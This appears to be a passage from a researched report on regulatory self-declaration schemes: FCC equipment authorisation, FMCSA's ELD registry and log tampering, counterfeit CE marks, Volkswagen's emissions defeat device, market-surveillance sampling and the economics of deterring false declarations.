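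Industry groups had defended SDoC before the registration proposal appeared. The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2025) described it as a successful program for "very low-risk, but important devices". In an earlier proceeding on test laboratories, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) argued that the FCC had been right in 2017 to stop requiring accreditation for equipment without a radio transmitter. Both groups represent companies that would have to register their products, but the risk of interference from a computer monitor has not obviously grown since 1996. The FCC's case for registration depends mainly on security, and a list of monitors would improve security only if someone used it to find and examine the suspicious ones.

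Ten trade groups, including TIA and CTA, asked for 30 more days to comment on the July proposals and 45 more to reply. The FCC's *Order* (2026) gave them one extra week for replies, until September 28, citing the urgency of national security. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents communications and AI infrastructure companies, objected that broad rules could make applicants liable for information they cannot verify. It also argued that the law lets the FCC regulate a device's potential for interference but does not give it general authority over where every component comes from. That objection would not defeat a simple list of products and responsible companies, but it would matter if the FCC also demanded a list of components.

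The FCC had apparently not reached a decision by late October. In the same notice, it had also proposed permanent rules on modifying older Covered List equipment, and the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, dated October 27, 2026, described those rules as still pending.

### Who has to consult a registry

A trucking company has a strong reason to check the ELD list, because its drivers can be penalized if it doesn't. When FMCSA revokes a device, carriers must switch to paper logs or logging software and install another device from the list, typically within 60 days. CDLLife, a news site for truckers, reported that after one such deadline, in February 2026, inspectors would order drivers still using a revoked device off the road and cite them for having no record of their hours.

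Checking the list only when buying the device is therefore not enough. FreightWaves advises carriers to check it at least once a quarter, but a quarter is longer than 60 days. A carrier that followed this advice and missed FMCSA's public notice could first learn of a revocation when an inspector stopped its truck.

Shoppers have much less reason to search the FCC's database before they buy a phone charger or a wireless speaker, and online they often could not, because the FCC ID was on the device or its label and they saw it only after delivery. Since 1979, FCC rules have required that buyers be able to see the ID at the time of purchase, but the FCC wrote those rules for physical shops. By 2023, online sales made up almost 73% of US consumer electronics revenue. In July 2026, the FCC made online marketplaces responsible for showing the ID of certified devices on the product page.

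A marketplace that sells a device itself, takes ownership of it or has physical access to it, for example in a warehouse, must show a valid FCC ID that belongs to that product. If a third-party seller ships the device directly, the marketplace must take reasonable steps to confirm that the ID exists in the FCC's database and must have the seller certify that it is accurate, but it does not have to confirm that the ID matches the product. The FCC's *Erratum* (2026) set the compliance dates at March 1, 2027, for the first case and June 1, 2027, for direct shipments.

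A dishonest seller who ships directly could copy the ID of a well-known phone and pass the marketplace's check. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had warned the FCC that marketplaces can confirm an ID exists but can't reliably match it to the product at scale. The FCC accepted that its tools were limited and ordered its staff to modernize the database. It also exempted used devices, listings that nobody updates after the rule takes effect, and small sellers whose goods the marketplace doesn't handle.

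The National Retail Federation argued that platforms could not confidently assess compliance for millions of products. The FCC answered that the federation's members had removed three million listings in six months under a voluntary program. Those removals show that marketplaces can find many illegal devices, but not that they can confirm the remaining listings comply.

Products under SDoC are exempt from the display rule for now. eBay and others had objected that no central database listed them, so a marketplace would have nothing to check a seller's statement against. The FCC has since proposed that marketplaces collect the compliance statement that comes with each SDoC product and take reasonable steps to verify it. Without a registry, marketplaces would mostly be reading a document the seller supplied.

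## How makers and users cheat after a product is declared compliant

An authority that checks a registry learns at most how the maker described the product when applying. The maker can change the product or the service behind it the next day, and a customer can misuse a device that works as declared. The best-documented cheating is in trucking, where logging devices monitor the people who buy them.

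### ELD providers that edit logs on request

Most ELDs come with a subscription. The device sends its records to the provider's computers, where the carrier's office can read them and support staff can help with mistakes, so the provider has access to the logs long after the sale. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that investigators have found that providers and carriers sometimes cooperate to manipulate logs.

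Former drivers of Extra Mile International, a carrier near Chicago with 207 trucks, allege that people calling themselves the company's "Log Department" gave them instructions and changed their hours through a group on the messaging app Telegram. The fullest account is Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network* (2026), which draws on court records from Cook County, Illinois. About half a dozen drivers gave sworn declarations, with screenshots of conversations. One driver was told to install Telegram so that the company could "fix" the driver's hours.

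Another driver was told that the group could reset "my 70 hours" without the usual break. Drivers at carriers that operate every day may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days, but they can restart the count by taking 34 consecutive hours off. A reset without the break would let a tired driver keep driving with a log that falsely showed those 34 hours of rest.

In May 2025 the court ordered Extra Mile and its ELD provider, Phoenix ELD, to preserve the hours records and the Telegram messages about them. Extra Mile's lawyers said the company could not comply because Phoenix owned and controlled the platform. In August they said that nobody at Extra Mile knew of any deleted messages because a company in Serbia handled that communication. A few weeks later, Extra Mile's managing partner testified that he was the Serbian company's sole owner but had no other involvement in it. Extra Mile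 had still not produced the records by March 2026 and faced a contempt hearing in April.

The drivers' lawyers also asked about Log365, a firm with the same owners as Phoenix that had never certified an ELD. The managing partner said he did not know whether Log365 could alter the logs Phoenix kept, and could not recall whether it had ever charged Extra Mile for anything. If Log365 did edit logs, nobody could have learned this from the registry, because FMCSA lists devices and their providers, not everyone who can access the records.

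These were still allegations when Overdrive reported them, and Extra Mile disputes them. A representative of its safety department said that departing drivers tell "all kinds of stories" and have "no actual proof", but added that he had not worked there at the time. The drivers all say the company fired them, so they may hold a grudge. Several declarations use similar wording, perhaps because the same lawyers helped write them, which makes them less independent of one another. Even so, sworn statements with screenshots are much better evidence than an anonymous complaint.

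FMCSA's official findings are narrower. The agency removed Phoenix from its list in October 2025, saying the device did not meet the minimum federal requirements, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes Phoenix ELD approval over compliance deficiencies* (2025). It removed another dozen devices on May 20, 2026, including Dragon ELD and Action ELD, again citing noncompliance, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA removes more than a dozen ELDs from registered list*. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that Dragon and Action shared an address and ownership with Phoenix.

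These removals fit the drivers' story but do not confirm it, because FMCSA does not usually explain what was wrong with a device. Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* noted the same lack of explanation for another ten revocations. One of those devices came from a provider whose earlier ELD had let a driver work for 47 hours before a deadly crash. When the stated reason is always the same, carriers cannot tell an honest company whose device has an ordinary technical fault from one that sells false logs. First ELD, which FMCSA removed on the same day as Dragon and Action, said it was correcting the problems the agency had identified.

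The drivers' lawyers say Phoenix is also linked to nine other ELDs, because one person organized all the companies and they share an address in Cheyenne, Wyoming. This is weaker evidence than common ownership, because agents in Wyoming commonly register many unrelated businesses at one address.

FMCSA made much more direct accusations on November 12, 2026, when it revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew 12 more. *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) lists the conduct the agency described. Some providers allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was moving. Others allegedly sent falsified logs to roadside inspectors. In some logs, trucks traveled at up to 130 miles per hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

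The impossible speeds appear when someone deletes driving hours but leaves the start and end points unchanged. A truck that covers 650 miles in ten hours averages 65 miles per hour, but deleting five of those hours makes it seem to have averaged 130. Falsified logs sent during an inspection are harder to notice because the officer relies on the file from the ELD system. If the provider has already changed that file, the officer may see a week with no violations.

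FMCSA gave these as examples, so they do not show that every provider on the November list sold false logs. FleetOwner reports that the formal ground was the providers' failure to meet federal registration requirements. But the agency was clearly no longer treating log editing as a rumor. A photograph in *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) shows a truck driver demonstrating to FMCSA's administrator, Derek Barrs, how an ELD provider can reset a driver's records.

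### Why the buyer does not complain

Regulators learn about many bad products from buyers. Someone who gets an electric shock from a kettle returns it, writes an angry review or calls a lawyer. But a carrier whose ELD hides driving time doesn't complain, because it bought the device for that purpose.

Two extra hours of driving at 65 miles per hour move freight another 130 miles. The carrier earns more from each truck, a driver paid by the mile may earn more too, and the provider keeps a customer. Other people on the road bear the risk of a crash, and honest carriers lose loads to rivals that promise faster delivery, but none of them can see the logs. In 2007 FMCSA expected trucking companies to want accurate recorders. Many do, but those that don't can now shop for a provider that will edit logs, and a provider that refuses may lose their business.

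Drivers are the most likely to object, because they have to drive tired. A driver at Extra Mile did complain that altering the logs was illegal. But drivers who report the cheating may lose their jobs, and the declarations in the Extra Mile case came from people who had already lost theirs.

### Invented drivers and crash rates

A carrier can also cheat without the provider's help. In December 2022, a truck hit a slow-moving party bus from behind on Interstate 64 near Williamsburg, Virginia, and killed three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that the truck driver was fatigued after driving for too long and that the carrier, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for fictitious drivers. The carrier could assign some of the driving to these accounts to keep the real driver's recorded hours within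 the limit. The ELD could still have met the specification, which did not require it to check that a second driver was in the truck.

In that crash, investigators traced fatigue to excessive hours, and those hours to false accounts. It is much harder to show how often log tampering leads to crashes across the industry. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the inspectors' organization, published a study of the question in December 2026. The study combined US data from International Roadcheck, an inspection campaign held on May 12–14, 2026, with two years of carriers' crash and inspection records. Lockridge (2026), in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*, reported that carriers cited for ELD tampering had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than carriers not identified with tampering.

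CVSA itself warned that the study found only associations, and the cited carriers may have been worse at safety in general. FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026) reported that inspectors took the cited carriers' drivers off the road in 7.31% of cases, compared with 3.42% for other carriers. Their vehicles also failed inspections more often. Editing a log doesn't cause mechanical faults, so the vehicle failures suggest that a company that fakes its hours also neglects maintenance and perhaps training. Either could raise its crash rate, even if the false logs made no difference.

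The comparison has other problems. The second group, carriers that inspectors did not catch tampering, probably includes some that did tamper, because this cheating is hard to see from the roadside. If tampering is dangerous, including those carriers would make the gap look smaller than it is. But inspectors tend to look more closely at carriers with a poor record, so they are more likely to catch tampering at companies that already crash a lot, which would make the gap look larger. Carriers that tamper may also drive more miles with each truck, which would raise their crash rate per truck even if each mile were equally safe.

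The figure may also be based on few carriers. Inspectors issued only 146 out-of-service orders for ELD tampering during the campaign, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Crashes are rare, so a few carriers with very bad records could change the estimate a lot. Because the study looked back over two years of crashes, some may have happened before the carrier began tampering.

The figure is still useful, because an inspector who finds a tampered log has good reason to look harder at the rest of that company, whatever caused its earlier crashes. The American Trucking Associations also cited it, rounded to 56%, in its November case for independent certification. It supports that case less well. A careless carrier with an accurate ELD might still have bad brakes, so the figure does not show how many crashes accurate ELDs would prevent.

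### False statements about the maker

Some companies lie about themselves rather than the product. In February 2024, the testing organization Consumer Reports reported on cheap video doorbells made by Eken, a Hong Kong company. Large online stores sold them under Eken's name and several other brands. Consumer Reports found that a stranger with physical access to a doorbell could take control of it with a phone app, and that the doorbells sent their owners' internet addresses and Wi-Fi network names without encryption. They also lacked a visible FCC ID.

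The FCC then investigated, and in November 2024 it proposed a fine. It alleged that Eken had given a false address for its agent in the United States, a charge that had little to do with how the cameras worked.

A false address for a US agent matters because the FCC reaches a foreign company through its agent, who accepts legal papers on the company's behalf. Applicants for certification have had to name a US-based agent since the FCC changed its rules in 2022, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), the July order that also proposed the registry of SDoC products. If the agent's address is false, officials may have a complete application and a certified product but nobody in the country to serve with a demand for documents.

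A Wi-Fi doorbell needs certification, so an accredited laboratory had to test Eken's doorbells and a certification body had to approve them before they could be sold. Testing the radio would not have shown whether Eken's US agent was real. Somebody would have had to contact the agent. On paper, the FCC was stricter with self-certified equipment, because the party responsible for an SDoC product must itself be in the United States, while a foreign holder of a certification needed only an agent there. The FCC has now proposed requiring a US-based party for certified equipment too, one that would be liable for violations instead of merely passing on the FCC's letters as an agent does.

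Companies have a stronger motive to hide who they are when the law bans certain makers. Applicants for FCC certification must attest whether they are on the Covered List, or are a subsidiary or affiliate of a company that is. In October 2025, the FCC clarified when a company counts as having "produced" a device, so that companies on the list could not escape the ban by rebranding or by making only part of the product. An examiner can't tell whether a device is banned by testing it, because identical hardware may be legal from one company and illegal from another.

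### Marks on products that have not earned them

The CE marking is easier to fake than a registry entry because anyone with a printer can add the letters to a package. The European Commission told the European Parliament in 2008 that it regarded a mark with the letters too close together as the CE marking in the wrong proportions. It knew of no separate "China Export" mark, despite a popular rumor that some Chinese factories use one. Shoppers can't tell from the spacing whether a product was tested, since a careless maker may print the mark badly on a safe product and a dishonest one can copy it perfectly onto an untested one.

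Misuse of certificates was widespread and well documented during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the EU, masks that protect the wearer by filtering the air need more than the maker's own assessment: a notified body must also examine the design and oversee production. In the spring of 2020, hospitals and governments needed huge numbers of these masks, and many bought from suppliers they did not know. The European Safety Federation, a trade association for protective equipment, collected examples of the paperwork that came with the masks. Many of the "certificates" came from organizations that were not notified bodies for protective equipment. These documents carried seals and the names of European standards but had no legal value as proof that the masks complied.

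A buyer could have caught many of these by looking up the organization in the NANDO database. Few people making emergency purchases would have known to do this, and a supplier could also copy a real body's four-digit number. In March 2020 the Commission recommended that authorities temporarily accept masks that had not finished the normal procedure, or even lacked the CE mark, if they were safe enough. During that period, buyers could not rely on the mark to tell whether a mask was legal.

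These fakes also show a limit of third-party certification. When the law requires a certificate, dishonest sellers have a reason to forge one, and the requirement protects only buyers or officials who check the certificate with the body that supposedly issued it.

Sellers also misuse the FCC's logo. It was compulsory on some self-approved products until 2017. Since then, printing it on equipment that has gone through the proper authorization procedure has been optional, so buyers can't tell from a missing logo whether a device is authorized. Sellers misuse the logo by putting it on devices that lack authorization, such as an untested power supply. They also put it on devices that don't need authorization. The electronic controls in a dishwasher, for example, are exempt, so a logo there wrongly suggests that the machine has met an FCC requirement. EU law likewise forbids the CE mark on products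 that no CE rule covers, such as shampoo.

An FCC logo on an exempt dishwasher is unlikely to cause radio interference. But if such logos become common, customers and customs officers learn to ignore them, and the logo no longer helps them spot an untested power supply. The FCC reopened its rule on the logo in the same July 2026 notice that proposed SDoC registration.

### Volkswagen and products that recognize the test

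Volkswagen's diesel cars had the official approval that makers need before they can sell a new car. In the United States this is a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in Europe it is type approval from a national authority. Makers run many of the tests themselves. The EPA can repeat them in its own laboratory, but that would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its software recognized the official test and kept the emissions controls working properly during it. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

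The cheating came to light because researchers tested the cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars. It had expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In results published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was possible to meet the rule on the road.

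Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall in December 2014. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found their emissions still too high. They and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen gave a proper explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The software turned out to be in about 11 million cars worldwide. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

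Self-certification did not cause this fraud, since a second laboratory running the same test would also have been fooled. Retesting a computer monitor's radio noise is reliable only if the monitor behaves the same way in the laboratory as on a desk. Software makes that assumption less safe. A published test procedure helps honest makers prepare, but it also helps a dishonest programmer write software that recognizes the test.

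Volkswagen's customers did not complain about the emissions either, although most were victims of the fraud rather than participants. Many had chosen the cars because Volkswagen advertised them as clean. The cars drove well and used little fuel, and drivers could not see the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

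## How false declarations are found and punished

A false declaration can go unnoticed for years because authorities check only a small share of the products on the market. What they find depends a good deal on the kind of harm. A neighbor may complain about radio interference, and a customs officer can open a parcel and check whether a label is missing. But few people who can see an edited truck log want to report it.

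### Roadside inspections of truck logs

An inspector who stops a truck asks the driver to send the ELD's file and reads it with government software, which flags gaps and errors. To catch a false entry that fits the rest of the file, the inspector needs evidence from outside the device, such as a fuel receipt printed at 3 a.m. when the log shows the driver asleep. The 2015 ELD rule requires carriers to keep up to eight such documents per driver per day. FMCSA investigators who visit a carrier's office can compare these documents with months of logs.

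Inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for falsified records in 2025, the second most common driver violation, according to TTNews' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. Many of these cases may not involve a noncompliant electronic logging device (ELD), since a driver can enter loading time as rest and a compliant ELD will accept it. Inspectors have distinguished tampering from other false logs only since April 1, 2026, when new criteria also required them to take the driver off the road for it, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026).

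The International Roadcheck campaign six weeks later was the first large trial of the new criteria, and its main theme for drivers was ELD tampering. Inspectors did 54,575 inspections in three days and ordered 3,184 drivers off the road, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the 146 orders for ELD tampering made up 3.7% of the driver violations that led to such orders. That is about one for every 370 inspections.

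The true rate is probably higher. The organizers announced the dates and the theme in February, so a carrier with violations to hide could leave its trucks parked for the three days. Inspectors would also miss logs that the provider had already rewritten.

A tampered log is also evidence against a driver or a carrier, but building a case against the company that made the device takes more work. FMCSA has to notice that many suspicious logs come from one brand, or hear about it from a driver or a rival provider. Its removals give a rough idea of how often it builds such a case. It revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). By May 20, 2026, the total since January 2025 had reached 79, according to CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026), so the agency removed 41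 devices in under five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

In 2025, each of the roughly one thousand listed devices had, on average, about a 4% chance of removal. The chance must have been higher for devices with false declarations, but nobody knows by how much. FMCSA caught about a fifth of them that year if there were 200, but fewer than one in twelve if there were 500.

### Market surveillance in the European Union

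Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, allows national authorities to demand the technical file, enter a company's premises without warning, and take a product apart to see how it works. They can also buy the product under a false name, so they get the unit an ordinary customer would receive rather than one the maker has picked out.

Customs officers can stop a shipment if the CE mark or the documents are missing, or if they suspect that the goods are dangerous. They then notify the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not ask them within four working days to keep holding the goods, they normally have to release them. An officer who doubts a phone charger therefore needs a quick answer from a specialist, who may have thousands of other chargers to assess. In 2024, about 4.6 billion parcels worth no more than €150 each (some 12 million a day) entered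 the EU, twice as many as in 2023.

Authorities from several countries also run joint campaigns, in which they check the same types of product in the same way. The European Chemicals Agency coordinated one of the larger campaigns and published the results in December 2023. Inspectors checked more than 2,400 consumer products for restricted chemicals and found that about 18% broke the rules. The rate was 16% for toys but 52% for electrical devices such as chargers, cables and headphones, often because of lead in the solder. Shoppers can't see the lead, and it doesn't stop a charger from working well, so complaints would rarely have exposed these products.

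Failure rates are much higher in tests of goods from online marketplaces. Toy Industries of Europe, the trade association of established toy makers, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on ten marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80% failed EU safety requirements. In 2025 the German consumer organization Stiftung Warentest and partners in other countries tested 162 chargers, baby toys and necklaces from the online retailers Temu and Shein, and about two-thirds failed. That November, French customs held the Shein parcels arriving at Paris's main airport, around 200,000 in total, and the government said about 80% of the items it checked were non-compliant.

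These percentages describe only the products that somebody chose to check. Toy Industries of Europe picked sellers its members complain about, and the French government targeted a single retailer during a public scandal. "Non-compliant" also covers both toys that a baby can choke on and safe toys that lack the manufacturer's address.

### How targeting distorts the figures

Official inspectors also choose what to test, and for good reasons. Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to set priorities by risk, taking account of the hazard, the company's record and consumer complaints. An invented example shows how this affects the statistics.

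Suppose that 1,000 products are on the market and 100 of them are non-compliant. Inspectors test the 100 that look most suspicious and find that 60 are non-compliant. They report a failure rate of 60%, and a newspaper concludes that most products are illegal, although the true rate is 10%. The 60% shows how good the inspectors are at choosing which products to test, since a random sample of 100 would have included only about 10 non-compliant ones.

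A small random sample would fix this. Suppose the inspectors also test 50 products drawn at random from the 900 they did not suspect, and two fail. That 4% failure rate suggests about 36 bad products among the 900. Adding the 60 already found gives 96 in 1,000, close to the true figure of 100. The estimate is rough, since one more failure in the sample would add 18 to the total, but it is far better than 60%.

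Authorities rarely spend money on random tests, because most find nothing and are hard for a manager to present as achievements. So nobody has a reliable figure for how many CE-marked products comply. For energy rules, the closest is a European Commission estimate, cited in a 2020 European Court of Auditors report, that 10% to 25% of products covered by the energy labeling and ecodesign laws did not comply. That range is wide, but well below the noncompliance rates found on the marketplaces.

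The same bias affects trends. If FMCSA's staff get better at spotting bad ELDs, or if customs officers turn their attention from shoes to chargers, the recorded failure rate goes up even if the products on the market haven't changed. A rising number of removals or alerts is therefore poor evidence that makers are becoming less honest.

### Sample testing and complaints at the FCC

The FCC leaves most of the routine checking of certified equipment to the 39 private bodies that approve it. Each has to test samples of the product types it has certified, with a target of 5%. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), the bodies were unsure whether they had to test 5% of a year's approvals within that calendar year. They often can't predict how many approvals they will issue in a year. The FCC ordered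 its staff to settle the point in new procedures, which will replace those of April 2022.

A more serious weakness is that the certification body may ask the maker for the sample. A maker that knows its mass-produced units are worse than the one it submitted for approval can send another good one. Some makers send nothing, and the new procedures must set out how the bodies report them. The body is also checking its own earlier decision about a paying customer, and a failed test embarrasses both of them. SGS, a large testing company, suggested that the FCC itself choose the products to audit and write to the makers. Another commenter, Jeremy Eugene Hackman, had found several non-compliant products on sale and asked for audits of randomly selected devices in the field. The FCC agreed that it should take a more active part but left the details to its staff.

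The FCC decided that significant failures must be made public, as they already are at the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It also ordered a confidential channel for tips. The Department of Justice had pointed out that people in the industry may keep quiet to protect their business relationships, and the FCC thought they would be especially afraid to report a company backed by a foreign government.

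This sampling doesn't cover products under SDoC, because no certification body has approved them and so none has a quota to fill. The FCC can demand the test records or a unit, but it needs a reason to ask, often a report of interference. In 2014 ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators in the United States, measured the power supply of a lamp for indoor plants, found that it far exceeded the limits, and complained to the FCC. Radio amateurs are unusual, however, because they own measuring equipment. Most people with a noisy radio don't know which device in their house, or next door, is causing the interference.

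Outsiders have also found problems with certified products. The FCC cited Consumer Reports when it proposed its fine against the doorbell maker Eken, and the FCC's chairwoman announced an audit of hundreds of other certifications that named the same US agent. Checking an agent's address costs much less than testing hundreds of devices, so it may be the most productive check per dollar, although it does not test radio emissions.

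### When a false declaration pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false declaration when the gain is larger than the loss it can expect. If G is the gain, p the chance of detection, F the fine and L the business lost after detection, cheating pays when

G > p(F + L).

The economist Gary Becker introduced this way of thinking about crime in 1968. Suppose a maker saves $200,000 by skipping tests and using cheaper parts, and the authorities have a 5% chance of catching it each year. Its chance of going three years without being caught is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so p, the chance that it is caught, is about 14%. To deter it, the fine and the lost business must total about $1.4 million, because 14% of $1.4 million is roughly $200,000.

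A fine equal to the gain deters only if detection is certain. When p, the overall chance of detection, is 14%, the total loss has to be seven times the gain. Authorities can also deter false declarations by detecting more of them. If they doubled the yearly chance of detection to 10%, p would rise to 27% and the necessary loss would fall to about $740,000.

L varies widely between companies. A well-known kettle maker could lose many millions in sales after a public recall, so it has good reason to be honest even where the fines are trivial. A seller with an invented brand name on an online marketplace loses almost nothing, because it can return the next month under another name. L is also small for an ELD provider whose customers want edited logs.

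The formula assumes that companies know p and treat a small risk of a big loss like a certain small loss. Real managers may fear the big loss more than this, or may never think about it. The formula also leaves out honesty. Most makers presumably test their products without working out whether they could get away with skipping the tests. The formula is most useful for the minority who would cheat if it were profitable.

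### What a false declaration costs in practice

The FCC proposed fining Eken $734,872, the statutory maximum. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the fine covered three applications with a false address for the US agent and one failure to answer the agency's questions, at $183,718 each. The amount did not depend on how many doorbells Eken had sold, which the FCC did not know because Eken had not answered its questions.

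Because of the cap, a company whose full answer would reveal many violations may do better to say nothing and risk a single penalty for silence. In 2026 the FCC proposed a penalty against another company, SZ Knowact, which had not answered its inquiry or a follow-up letter.

The FCC can impose larger fines when it counts many violations. In 2020 it fined HobbyKing, a seller of model aircraft and drone parts, $2,861,128 over unauthorized radio equipment. The FCC does not have to prove that an applicant meant to deceive it, because a false written statement made without a reasonable basis breaks the rules. The government can also seize equipment, and criminal convictions can lead to prison.

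A fine deters only companies that expect to pay it. In 2016 the FCC fined C.T.S., a Chinese seller of signal jammers, $34.9 million. The agency tried to deliver the legal papers through the Chinese authorities under an international treaty, got no response, and never received the money. If q is the chance that the agency collects, the formula becomes p(qF + L). For C.T.S., q turned out to be zero, so a fine ten times as large would have made no difference. The FCC's proposal to require a liable party in the United States could therefore deter more than a higher maximum fine would.

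The rule on truthful applications rarely applies to SDoC products, because their makers don't file applications. The FCC can still penalize a company for selling non-compliant equipment or refusing to hand over its records. Sporton, a testing company, asked the FCC to establish legal liability for breaking the SDoC rules. Sporton would gain business if makers worried more about their test results. The liability it asked for largely exists already, and the problem is that the FCC seldom learns of violations.

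In the EU, each member state sets its own fines, and Regulation 2019/1020 requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Germany's Product Safety Act caps them at €100,000 for the more serious administrative offenses and €10,000 for the rest. Under Germany's general law on administrative offenses, a fine should exceed what the offender gained and may go over the cap to do so. But a fine slightly above the gain is still far less than seven times the gain. German authorities can also order a recall, which will often cost the company more than the fine.

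The ELD scheme has the weakest penalty for the maker. The 2015 rule provides for removal from the list but sets no fine for a provider that certifies falsely. Heavy Duty Trucking explained that the penalties for using a revoked device fall on carriers and drivers. FMCSA can also fine a carrier about $16,000 for each record it knowingly falsified, but it can't similarly fine the company that sold the carrier the means to do so.

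Federal prosecutors could charge such a provider with lying to the government. A convicted company faces a fine of up to $500,000, or twice its gain if that is more, and individuals face up to five years in prison. But prosecution is unlikely, because some providers are abroad and prosecutors would have to show that the provider knew its certification was false, which is hard with a phrase as vague as "sufficiently tested".

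With the 14% chance of detection from the example, the fines alone compare as follows:

| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at 14% |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, proposed for Eken | $734,872 | about $105,000 |
| FCC, imposed on HobbyKing | $2,861,128 | about $408,000 |
| FCC, imposed on C.T.S. | $34.9 million, unpaid | nothing |
| Germany, usual maximum | €100,000 | about €14,000 |
| FMCSA, on an ELD provider | no fine in the ELD rule | nothing |

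Only the HobbyKing fine is large enough to deter the maker that saves $200,000, though a smaller fine could deter it if it also had a business worth protecting. The 14% chance of detection is an assumption. The real chance could be much higher for a large importer that customs officers know well, or much lower for an SDoC power supply. If it were 50%, Eken's fine would also be enough, but the German maximum would still be too small, and there is no FMCSA fine.

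### Evidence from self-regulation

According to the formula, companies should behave better when inspections become more frequent or fines increase. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested something close to this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The EPA had offered to reduce or waive penalties for companies that found, reported and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of the plants that accepted the offer went on to comply better.

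Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, as the formula predicts for p. But plants that had volunteered under an explicit threat of sanctions were less likely to follow through than those that volunteered without one, even though a larger F can only help in the formula. One explanation is that threatened companies sign up to escape punishment and lose interest once the danger has passed, while those that volunteer unprompted already meant to improve. If so, the threat changed who volunteered and did not make anyone behave worse.

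Plants with a poor record of compliance were also less likely to follow through, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on the word of companies known for breaking rules. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Unlike ELD makers, though, a chemical plant has a fixed address where an inspector can visit it every year.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines Responsible Care, a program with almost no enforcement. The American chemical industry started it in 1989, a few years after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's trade association had to commit to principles and codes on safety and pollution. In its first decade, the program did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel anyone for ignoring the codes.

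King and Lenox used the emissions that plants must report to the EPA, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Some members probably joined for the good name and left the expensive work to others, as the formula predicts when p and F are close to zero. Members tended to be larger companies with well-known brands, and they started out dirtier, so they may have differed from non-members in ways the comparison missed. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used a different method to deal with this problem and found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

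Responsible Care asked companies for better conduct in general, whereas a declaration of conformity covers specific legal requirements, and a false one breaks the law. The two are therefore most alike when nobody enforces that law. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a scheme in October 2015, after Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged the transfer of his Facebook data to the United States under Safe Harbor. In paragraph 81, the court accepted that a country may use self-certification to protect personal data, but said the system's reliability depends essentially on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" that allow violations to be identified and punished in practice.

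The court struck down Safe Harbor mainly for other reasons, above all because the privacy principles did not bind the American authorities that could access the data. Paragraph 81 therefore states a principle of data protection, not a general rule for product law. But it expresses the formula's point in legal terms, that penalties on paper deter little if p is close to zero. Safe Harbor's record is consistent with this. The Federal Trade Commission, which was supposed to enforce the scheme, brought no case for false claims or broken promises in the scheme's first eight years and only ten by late 2013, the year in which Galexia counted 427 false claims of membership. The Commission's cases typically ended in an agreement not to repeat the violation, with no fine for a first offense.

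## How products are removed and how they come back

The ELD rule sets no fine for false certification, so FMCSA's main sanction is to remove the device from the registry, which ends the provider's legal business in it. The provider gets at least a month's warning and can often have the device relisted, but the trucking companies that bought it have to pay for a replacement.

### The ELD procedure and its timeline

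Under section 5.4 of the ELD specification, FMCSA starts by sending the provider a written notice. The notice must give the agency's reasons for proposing removal and any corrections the provider must make to stay on the list. The provider then has 30 days to respond by disputing the facts or explaining how it will fix the problems. If it doesn't respond, FMCSA removes the device.

If the provider responds in time, FMCSA reviews the response and withdraws, changes or affirms the notice. The eCFR text sets no deadline for this decision. The provider then has 60 days to take any action FMCSA requires, and FMCSA removes the device if the provider does not. After removal, the provider has 30 days to request an administrative review and must explain what error FMCSA made. This review has no deadline either, and nothing in section 5.4 puts the device back on the list in the meantime.

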